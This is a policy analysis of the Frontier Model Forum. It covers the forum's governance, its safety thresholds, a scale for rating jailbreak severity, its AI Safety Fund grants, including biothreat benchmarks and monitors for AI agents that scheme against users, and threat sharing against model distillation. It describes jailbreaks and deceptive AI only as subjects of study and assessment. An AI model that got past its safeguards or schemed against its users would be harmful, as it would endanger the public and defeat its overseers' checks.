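| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
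| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Five of the six have titles in policy, public affairs or responsible AI. Foster's title does not make her exact role clear. People in these roles are a natural choice for an organisation that deals with governments, and the companies' technical staff contribute through expert working groups. However, some of the people who oversee the FMF's technical guidance ordinarily manage their employer's relations with the governments that may use it.

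Nobody on the list comes from outside the member companies. The tax return for the first year listed four of the five voting directors as independent, but on that form the word means, roughly, that the organisation does not pay a director or do business with them or their family. A member company's policy chief therefore counts as independent of the FMF, though the FMF's own executive director does not.

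The FMF also has a conflict-of-interest policy. Every director must sign a statement each year that they have read and will follow it, and certain people must disclose financial interests and family relations that could cause a conflict. These rules can catch a director who steers a contract to a relative, but they do little about the main conflict, which is that the directors work for the companies whose conduct the FMF writes about. Disclosure adds little there because everybody already knows who employs the directors, just as everybody at ASME could know who employed John James.

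The founders promised in their 2023 announcement to create an Advisory Board to guide the FMF's strategy and priorities, according to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Neither the annual report nor the FMF's description of its governance mentions such a board. Advisers would have no vote, but they could see drafts early and object publicly if the members ignored them.

### Advice without lobbying

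The FMF states that it "does not engage in lobbying". Its tax return for the year to June 2024 supports this, as the FMF reported that its only lobbying costs were for in-house work and came to $2,000 or less. However, the FMF has been active mainly with technical agencies, and most of that contact falls outside the tax definition of lobbying. Its members also remain free to lobby in their own names or through other associations.

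In February 2024 the FMF became a founding member of the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, set up to work with outside organisations. By July 2026 it had filed five public comments with the federal government. Two went to NIST, one on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models (September 2024) and one on the outline of a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI (September 2025). Another went to the AI Safety Institute, on the safety of AI models used in chemistry and biology (December 2024). The other two responded to the government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan (March 2025) and to CAISI's questions about the security of AI agents (March 2026).

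Its own publications often appeared close to these comments. The FMF published early best practices for safety evaluations less than six weeks before it commented on NIST's misuse guidance. Its classification of biological safety tests came out 17 days after its comment on chemical and biological models. It answered CAISI about agents in March 2026 and published a brief on agent security on 3 June, the day before it testified to a House subcommittee on the security of AI. (Whether such testimony counts as lobbying depends on whether it takes a position on particular legislation.)

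Having the same experts prepare both kinds of document is efficient, and agencies get advice from people who have just worked through the problem. The dates do not show that the advice changed anything. To show that it did, someone would have to compare an agency's drafts from before and after the FMF commented and check whether others had asked for the same change. Members can also comment separately, so an agency that hears the same view from the FMF and several of its members could easily mistake a single industry position for broad agreement.

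There is less evidence of FMF involvement in other countries' rule-making. All five comments on the list answered American requests, and none went to the European Union. The FMF did hold a side event at France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, where speakers discussed how to harmonise companies' safety frameworks and move towards common global standards. Such an event may shape what officials and companies later treat as normal, but it produces no text to compare with a law.

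### Where a threshold comes from

Much of the FMF's written work concerns what it calls frontier AI frameworks. In these, a developer lists the dangerous capabilities that worry it, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds and plans extra safeguards for any model that reaches one. For example, a company that fears a model could coach an untrained person through making a pathogen specifies how much help would be too much, gives the model structured tests in biology and has experts interpret the results. If the model reaches that threshold, the company adds protections or delays the release. The company makes the decision at each step and chooses how to run the tests. The FMF's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that developers' methods differ with their resources, the capabilities they expect and their plans for deployment.

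That paper opened a series of technical reports on putting the frameworks into practice. Later reports cover thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and cyber risks. Including third-party assessments is a little awkward, because the FMF draws its expertise from its members, the companies that would be assessed. Their experience is still useful, because outside testers need to know what access a company can safely give and how long a proper test takes.

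The clearest example of a threshold text is the issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which the FMF published on 12 May 2025. It sets out what the FMF calls an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. It also gives initial guidance on the evidence a company should use to decide whether a model has reached that threshold. The FMF says that meetings every two months with biosafety specialists from inside and outside its member firms helped to inform the brief.

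There is no documented case of a company or an agency taking its wording from this brief. That is weak evidence against its influence, because the brief probably borrowed more wording than it supplied. Several members had published their own frameworks before May 2025, and the brief reports what the industry had come to agree on. A phrase that appears in both the brief and a company's later framework may have come from an earlier framework by that company or a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly draws on discussions among experts from member firms and presents the emerging industry consensus on thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities.

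The word "consensus" may have more effect than the rest of the text in these papers. It means here that the leading developers broadly agree, but a busy official could read it in the stricter sense of OMB's circular. Once the FMF has published a consensus, any member can cite it to a regulator, customer or court as evidence that its own threshold is normal.

Another brief, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The FMF describes the scheme as the preliminary thinking of its member firms. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone do harm. But a company could use the same argument to withhold a poor result because it is embarrassing. Only someone who can see the result, such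 as a government body with access to the private tier, could tell the two motives apart.

### Rating jailbreaks

In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic because of a jailbreak, a repeatable technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Anthropic then had to suspend its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026), officials disagreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how severe the jailbreak was. The two sides then began working on a framework to assess the severity of jailbreaks and guide possible government intervention.

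Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that less capable models could do similar things, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, records these objections in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the government heard about the jailbreak from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and both companies belong to the FMF.

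When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service, it published an early draft of a severity scale and invited criticism. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to write the scale, and compared it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. In November, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released Version 1.0 of its own scale, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) also called CVSS-style. The FMF's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, does not mention Anthropic's draft, but the four categories closely match it. The table's descriptions follow Anthropic's definitions.

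| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft | FMF Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of target or task it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker could obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

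At least four FMF members had therefore worked on a scale with nearly the same structure months before the FMF released its own. The FMF's scale is the clearest case of an FMF text that began at a member company, and also the FMF text closest to a government decision.

The FMF's method combines scores in the four categories to place a jailbreak in a tier. Anthropic's draft describes one way to do this. The assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can then raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but cannot lower it.

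Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have counted as serious. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

This is a sensible way to measure danger, and it also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The company had argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models could do similar things. On its scale, the first point lowers the score for breadth and the second lowers the score for capability gain. The comparison with existing tools would also help every developer. If several companies release models that can find a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model is rated less serious,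 even though attackers as a whole are better equipped than before. None of the four categories covers other factors a government might reasonably want to consider, such as how many people use the model or how quickly its developer noticed the problem.

A member whose model has been jailbroken would want a low rating on the scale, while its competitors might prefer a high one. Amazon's reported role in June shows that members do not always protect each other, so having several of them agree on a method gives some protection against one company skewing it in its own favor. That protection does not extend to interests they share, and all of them have reason to fear a rule under which one jailbreak can take a product off the market.

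Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework in the announcement. The annual report lists three of the five, Larter, Crampton and Baker, as FMF board members, and only Amazon's Hart Rossman has a job title in security. The endorsements show that these companies will publicly support the method, but they are not an outside review of it.

Outsiders have until 21 December 2026 to comment, about six weeks after the release. The FMF says it will review the feedback "in consultation with our members" and add what is relevant to an updated version. This process seems more open than the one used for most of its papers, but it falls short of what OMB expects for a voluntary consensus standard, because outsiders have only an advisory role and members help decide which comments to adopt. The FMF has not promised to publish the comments or its reasons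 for rejecting them, and its announcement includes no appeals procedure.

The FMF plans to test the framework further on various jailbreaks. It wants to find out whether assessors agree with one another and whether a higher rating really means more danger. The test would be especially informative if the company that built the model, a competitor and an independent researcher all rated the same jailbreak. If the company's own staff consistently gave lower scores, an agency would know not to let developers rate their own products. The announcement lists policymakers among the people the framework is meant to help, but does not name any agency that has agreed to use it.

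### Who else could write these papers?

Members of the FMF set the thresholds in their own frameworks, help write the papers that describe those thresholds as the industry's consensus, and appoint every listed board member. A biosafety specialist who thinks the FMF's threshold is too lenient can say so at a working group or in the press, but has no vote on what the FMF publishes.

The arrangement could raise or lower safety standards. A cautious company can use the FMF to persuade a careless one, which may be embarrassed to be the only member without a proper testing plan. But an association that needs its members' agreement may settle for whatever the least cautious member will accept. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on whether one company can block a paper. The annual report and the tax return do not describe how the board votes, and the finished briefs do not show what anyone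 wanted to include but had to drop.

The FMF's defenders reasonably reply that nobody else could do the work. Only the developers know how their safeguards perform against real users, what their unreleased models can do and which tests have turned out to be useless. An outside committee without that knowledge might set a threshold that no test can measure. The FMF also publishes its papers for anyone to criticise, and it cannot force anyone to follow them. By that argument, the realistic alternative to an industry paper in 2024 or 2025 was often no paper, and an agency is better off with a biased document it can check than with nothing.

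This reply is persuasive on questions of measurement, because other experts can show that a test is weak. It is less persuasive on how much danger is acceptable, because developers have no special insight into that question and earn money from releasing the model. The biosafety brief covers both what evidence to collect and where to set the threshold for acceptable danger.

Whether the papers remain voluntary in practice depends on how others use them. The National Electrical Code was voluntary too, until governments adopted it. If officials used the jailbreak ratings to decide when to suspend a model, a developer that had never joined the FMF could lose its product under a rating scale written by its competitors. Its only chance to influence that scale would have been to send an email before 21 December.

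The FMF could reduce these worries without giving up its members' expertise. It could publish the comments it receives, note where members disagreed, and separate its advice on testing from its views on acceptable risk. It could also set up the Advisory Board that its founders promised in 2023 and fill it with people who do not work for AI companies.

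## The AI Safety Fund

The FMF also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays universities, non-profits and small firms outside its member companies to study questions such as whether frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies that build those models supplied part of the money.

### From an outside manager to the FMF

In July 2023 the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report flaws in their models. In October they launched a research fund of more than $10 million, through which the FMF would help pay for this outside scrutiny. The FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* called the fund an important part of fulfilling the pledge.

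Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the AI Safety Fund, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later listed as Schmidt Sciences) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts the total at $12 million, more than twice the Forum's own operating revenue for those two years combined. It does not break the total down by donor.

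The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that also worked on climate, food systems and public health, ran the fund at first. An advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grant-making experience was to support its work. Meridian provided some separation between the companies and the researchers, but not much. In its launch notice, Meridian called the FMF a partner and said it planned to draw on the expertise of the FMF's member companies.

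The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it would lay off most of its staff and close by the end of September, citing a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for American non-profits. The FMF, which dates the announcement to June, took over the fund.

Meridian was looking for other organisations to take on its projects, and nothing in this sequence suggests that the companies pushed it out. But a university or foundation could presumably have run a fund of this size. In 2023, the FMF's connection to the developers had been the best argument for an outside manager. In a later website notice, which survives in an unofficial copy, the AI Safety Fund praised the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities.

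### Where the money went

The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biosafety evaluations, ways to handle dangerous capabilities, and methods for spotting deceptive behaviour by AI. The fund invited particular researchers to apply rather than holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, posted in April 2024.

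Meridian published open calls for the second round in late 2024, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100 proposals. The FMF awarded over $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025 and announced them on 11 December. The average grant was about $473,000, up from about $333,000 in the first round.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The University of Illinois is testing the cyberattack risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

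The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, but the FMF says in its annual report that it allocated "more than $10m" through the fund. It does not explain the difference, which could be running costs or money committed outside the two rounds. About $2.8 million of the $12 million is left if only the announced grants count, but less than $2 million if the FMF's figure is used.

In August 2026, the fund's page still listed only two rounds, and its latest news item was the December announcement. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks".

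### A test that virologists find hard

The fund's best-known project is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed it with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. The test has 322 questions about laboratory work, many of which include original photographs or microscope images. A typical question describes a virus, the cells a researcher is growing it in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. SecureBio wanted questions that a web search would not answer, because researchers share much practical knowledge with colleagues but never publish it in a journal.

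Chow reported in *Time* (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. These models are now well behind the frontier. The result shows that, on paper, they could give better troubleshooting advice than most specialists, but not that a novice with that advice could do the work.

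The researchers sent their results to the major AI companies before publication. xAI, a non-member, published a framework in which it acknowledged the paper and said it might add safeguards for virology questions. OpenAI told *Time* that it had added new protections against biological misuse to its latest models. Anthropic began reporting scores on the test but proposed no specific measures in response, and Google declined to comment.

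Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists 279 questions in the full set and excludes the 172 that need images. Human experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107. The FMF also makes the dataset available to regulators and academic researchers, so people outside the companies can run the test.

### A benchmark for bacterial threats

Nemesys Insights, a private company, took a different approach to bacterial weapons. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that an overall score can hide the danger. A model might fail 75% of the questions and still be alarming if its answers to the other 25% together give fairly complete instructions for one task. A state laboratory and a small group of extremists would also need different kinds of help, some of which has little to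 do with biology.

The researchers therefore sorted possible attacks into broad categories, then into smaller elements, tasks, the questions an attacker might ask, and finally the exact prompts to give a model. Ten biosecurity experts contributed to this structure and checked it. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filled it by collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based writing, role-play by mock attackers and older benchmarks. They narrowed these to 1,010 by removing duplicates and looking for prompts that would reveal "uplift", meaning help beyond what an attacker could already get from ordinary sources.

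*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which people judged one frontier model's answers to the prompts. It concludes that the benchmark is a viable way to assess a model quickly and to decide which risks to reduce first. Testing one model is enough to show that the method runs, but not that it ranks models correctly. The benchmark is intended for developers and outside evaluators. The public version of the structure omits details of four of its nine categories, but people with an established record in AI safety can request those details.

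Nemesys has also worked for an FMF member. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Nemesys put 120 prompts to an Amazon model and had three experts score each answer. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's danger threshold for biological threats.

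The report is fairly unflattering, and Amazon published the numbers. But the roles overlap. Amazon is not among the fund's listed backers, but it has a seat on the board of the FMF, which awarded Nemesys a second grant in November 2025. SecureBio also received money in that round. Few organisations know how to build such tests, so experienced grantees are often the best choice. This scarcity also means that a small evaluator may depend on a few AI companies for both grants and clients.

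### What changed when Meridian left

The documents from Meridian's time say much more about independence than those that followed.

| Decision | Under Meridian | Under the FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics to fund | Meridian issued the calls, within a focus on testing models that the FMF had announced. Applicants could suggest related topics. | The FMF plans narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks". |
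| Who gets the grants | Evaluators used published criteria and a conflict-of-interest policy. The planned advisory committee included AI company experts. | The FMF describes a "rigorous review process" for the second round but does not name the reviewers. |
| What researchers publish | First-round results were to appear on the fund's website. Later calls favoured open release unless it could cause harm. | The announcement of the second round gives no rule. |

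The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for biosecurity research, which offered up to $600,000 per project, stated that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that applicants would not be ruled out for holding critical views of those funders. The fund repeated both promises a month later in its call for research on AI agents. The FMF's current page describes the research as independent, but not the fund. Employees of the fund's four corporate backers sit on the board of the FMF, which manages the fund, so the page could hardly call the fund independent of them.

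The FMF took over from Meridian during the second round. Applicants had submitted their proposals by the end of January 2025, months before Meridian announced its closure, and the FMF announced the winners in December. Meridian's evaluators may have done most of the selection before they left, but the FMF does not say in its account whether they did. The second round is therefore poor evidence of how the FMF chooses projects when it runs the whole process. How it awards the remaining money will be better evidence.

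Even under Meridian, the companies had some influence over what researchers could study. The biosecurity call linked to the FMF's own definition of a frontier model. The first round and the call on agents were limited to models that companies had already deployed. This limit had a practical reason, since outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use, but the fund's corporate backers could have given researchers access to their unreleased models.

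### Do sponsors shape findings?

The best evidence on how sponsorship relates to research findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, pooled 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, the first ratio would imply about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones.

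Weaker methods do not seem to explain the difference, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Even when trials are well run, a sponsor can make the published results more favourable by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, choosing a convenient outcome to measure, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products they already expect to work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias in the research.

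Studies of corporate money in AI have mostly measured how much of it there is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of AI faculty with known funding at four prominent universities had received support from large technology companies. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,187 papers on language processing and found that industry's presence had grown by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Neither study compares the conclusions of company-funded and other researchers on the same question, so neither can show whether the money changes findings. There does not appear to be an equivalent of the Cochrane comparison for AI.

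The size of the medical effect is a poor estimate for the AI Safety Fund because the funders' incentives differ. A drug company typically sponsors a trial of its own product and wants the trial to show that it works. The fund pools money from four competitors, none of which gains much if a grantee is lenient toward another's model. It is also less clear which results an AI company would want. A finding that a model outperforms virologists on virology questions may lead to expensive safeguards or new regulation, but it also advertises the model's ability and supports the FMF's position that frontier models are dangerous enough to need special care.

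The power to choose the research question does carry over. All four corporate backers stand to benefit more from research that treats danger as a property of models, which better tests and safeguards can address, than from research on whether companies keep their safety promises or release models too soon. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects in the second round is about a company's conduct, which is unsurprising because the calls asked for technical research. The projects may all be excellent, but checking each one for bias would not reveal that research on company conduct is missing.

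### Other donors and public results

Defenders of the fund can point to the philanthropists who share the cost and to the public results. Their best example is the virology test. The fund supported this work even though it embarrassed two of the fund's backers in a national magazine, and anyone with access to the dataset can check the scores. Such results are much better evidence than a company's unsupported claims about its own model.

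Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether the four philanthropic backers supplied half of the $12 million or a small fraction of it. Two of them also have other ties to the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. Both may sincerely want tougher safety research, but they are not disinterested. Co-funding protects researchers mainly if the philanthropic donors have a say in the grants, and they have none under the direct management the FMF describes.

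Publishing results is a stronger safeguard, but a less reliable one in biology, where a safety review can delay or prevent publication. Alongside the fund, the FMF and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, paid for a laboratory trial in which novices attempted a multi-step procedure with either an AI model or only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* said in June 2025 that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would first review the results to determine whether and when they would be published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a trial that fits this description. Among 153 novices, AI assistance made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks.

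Letting an independent board decide whether to publish such results is reasonable, and better than leaving the decision to the sponsor. But the board can still skew what the public sees, even if all its members act in good faith. A finding that AI did not help is safe to publish, while a detailed account of how it did help might be dangerous. If the board withholds only the dangerous findings, the published research will make the models look safer than they are. The FMF could correct for this by announcing every study when it begins and later naming those it withheld, without revealing their findings.

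## Sharing threat information between competitors

FMF members share some of what they learn about their models' weaknesses only with each other, not with the public or the AI Safety Fund's grantees. On 28 March 2025 the FMF announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The exchange lets one company fix a flaw that another has found. It also puts six competitors in regular private contact, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

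### What members can share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or tampered training data. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, and information about them includes who might be responsible and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

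Suppose Microsoft's testers find a prompt that gets several models to explain a dangerous step in growing a pathogen. Microsoft can pass the prompt to Google through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and Google can try it on Gemini and train Gemini to refuse. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including model evaluations, safeguards and incident response. All nine are for safety or security, so Google could not use the prompt to win over Microsoft's customers. Because the agreement is voluntary, Microsoft could also keep the prompt to itself.

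By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF had also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which have both harmless and dangerous purposes, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is plausible because a company can quickly check whether someone else's jailbreak works on its own model. But the FMF gave no figures for how many flaws members had shared or how quickly recipients had fixed them. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge the guidance because they cannot see the examples it is based on.

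### Agencies are not yet recipients

The FMF's mandate includes sharing information with governments, but the 2025 agreement restricts the exchange to member firms. In February 2026 the FMF planned to create channels that included governments "as needed", and in May it was still working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". NIST's website hosts the Frontier Model Forum's summary of the scheme, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks*, which explains the categories but contains no threat information.

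Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in written testimony that many developers already had voluntary channels with the government, including with CAISI. An agency that relies on these separate channels has to work out for itself whether two companies are describing the same flaw, while the companies can compare their findings through the FMF.

The FMF has a sound reason to keep regulators at some distance. Its May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. Companies would share less if taking part in the exchange could trigger a duty to report, because engineers who had to consult a lawyer before mentioning a near miss would mention fewer of them.

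However, the brief also recommends that the reporting rules define incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that will have to report, and set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Vague rules would produce many useless reports. But narrow definitions would also give the FMF's members less to report, and longer deadlines would give them more time to do it. With no agency in the exchange, all six companies could know about a serious flaw that the government didn't. Lawmakers could prevent this and still protect candid discussion by requiring companies to report incidents regardless of how they learned of them.

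### How cybersecurity handles the same problem

Banks, power companies and hospitals have long exchanged warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), usually one for each industry. A bank that spots a new attack sends the centre technical details, such as the attacker's network addresses, and the centre warns the other banks. Information sharing and analysis organisations (ISAOs) do similar work for groups that do not fit within a single industry. Many of these bodies also exchange warnings with federal agencies.

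Companies in these industries worried about antitrust law too. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found some companies reluctant to share threat information because of legal advice. The agencies said antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain threat information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also exempts the information they give the government from public-records requests. Congress wrote the Act to expire in September 2025, and it lapsed for about six weeks before Congress temporarily revived it.

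FMF members could probably use such a law to exchange evidence about hackers who had broken into a member's servers. It would not help them share information about a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, because the Act deals with conventional cybersecurity. For much of what the FMF's agreement covers, the members therefore have to rely on ordinary antitrust law and cautious legal advice.

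Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new institutions. He counted the FMF's own agreement among those channels, along with the ISACs and ISAOs. New bodies take years to earn trust, but the advice also suits the FMF, because a new public body might admit companies that the FMF leaves out and give agencies a seat from the start.

### Catching companies that copy models

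Adversarial distillation means collecting a more capable model's outputs on a large scale, in breach of its developer's terms, to train another model. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, a number that a busy legitimate customer could easily match.

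A shared record helps because a developer that spreads its questions across thousands of accounts at several companies may look unremarkable to each of them. Just Security cites a list of useful clues from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: account details, where the traffic comes from, how the accounts behave, and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that lets two companies tell they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. If the same prompts arrive at OpenAI and Anthropic from related networks, both have a reason to investigate.

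Meserole argues that distillation is a security problem because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A foreign government could then use the copy for cyberattacks. If the copy's developer releases its weights, anyone can run it with no company watching for misuse. Meserole has also testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber capabilities between closed and open-weight models narrowed similarly, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

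Those figures show that competitors are catching up, but they don't show how much of this is due to distillation, because competitors also improve their models through their own research. Meserole went further and told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation. This overstates the case, because a water company that repairs its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

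The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, summarising Bloomberg's report, cites an estimate by US authorities that adversarial distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue each year. One interpretation is that the FMF is helping its largest members protect their products from cheaper competitors, and that the security argument makes this easier to defend in Washington.

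Both readings can be true, because blocking a fraudulent account protects the public from an unsafe copy and the company from a competitor, whatever the company's main motive. But if the copying were harmless, such as an American start-up training a customer-service chatbot on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would have a commercial complaint but not much of a security one. The FMF's permitted uses, read strictly, would exclude that case, but nobody outside the exchange can check how members apply them.

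In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recommended that efforts against distillation focus on measures that would also counter other threats. Her examples included sharing threat intelligence and helping companies watch for misuse. This is a useful test of public benefit, since a system that also catches hackers is worth more to the public than one that only detects distillation. Toner also warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks.

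### Where antitrust law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can make such an agreement easier to reach, though the exchange is not in itself an agreement of this kind. If two developers know each other's launch dates, neither has to rush for fear that the other will launch first. A court may treat an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement, or find the exchange itself unlawful if it harms competition.

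Courts judge most information exchanges, like most safety standards, under the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, so a company cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies discuss.

| What one developer tells another | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| The text of a jailbreak | Low. It helps the recipient repair its model and reveals nothing about prices or plans. |
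| Which accounts it suspects of distillation | Low as a warning, but higher if the companies agree to refuse the same customers, which can look like a boycott. |
| The price or launch date of its next model | High. The recipient can adjust its own plans and compete less hard. |
| A proposal that both delay their next models | Highest. An agreement to do so could count as a limit on output. |

Good intentions do not remove the risk in the bottom row. Just Security argues that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

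The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The companies could therefore help each other recognise suspicious accounts, but each had to decide alone how to respond, which makes the cooperation Bloomberg reported in April narrower than its headline suggests.

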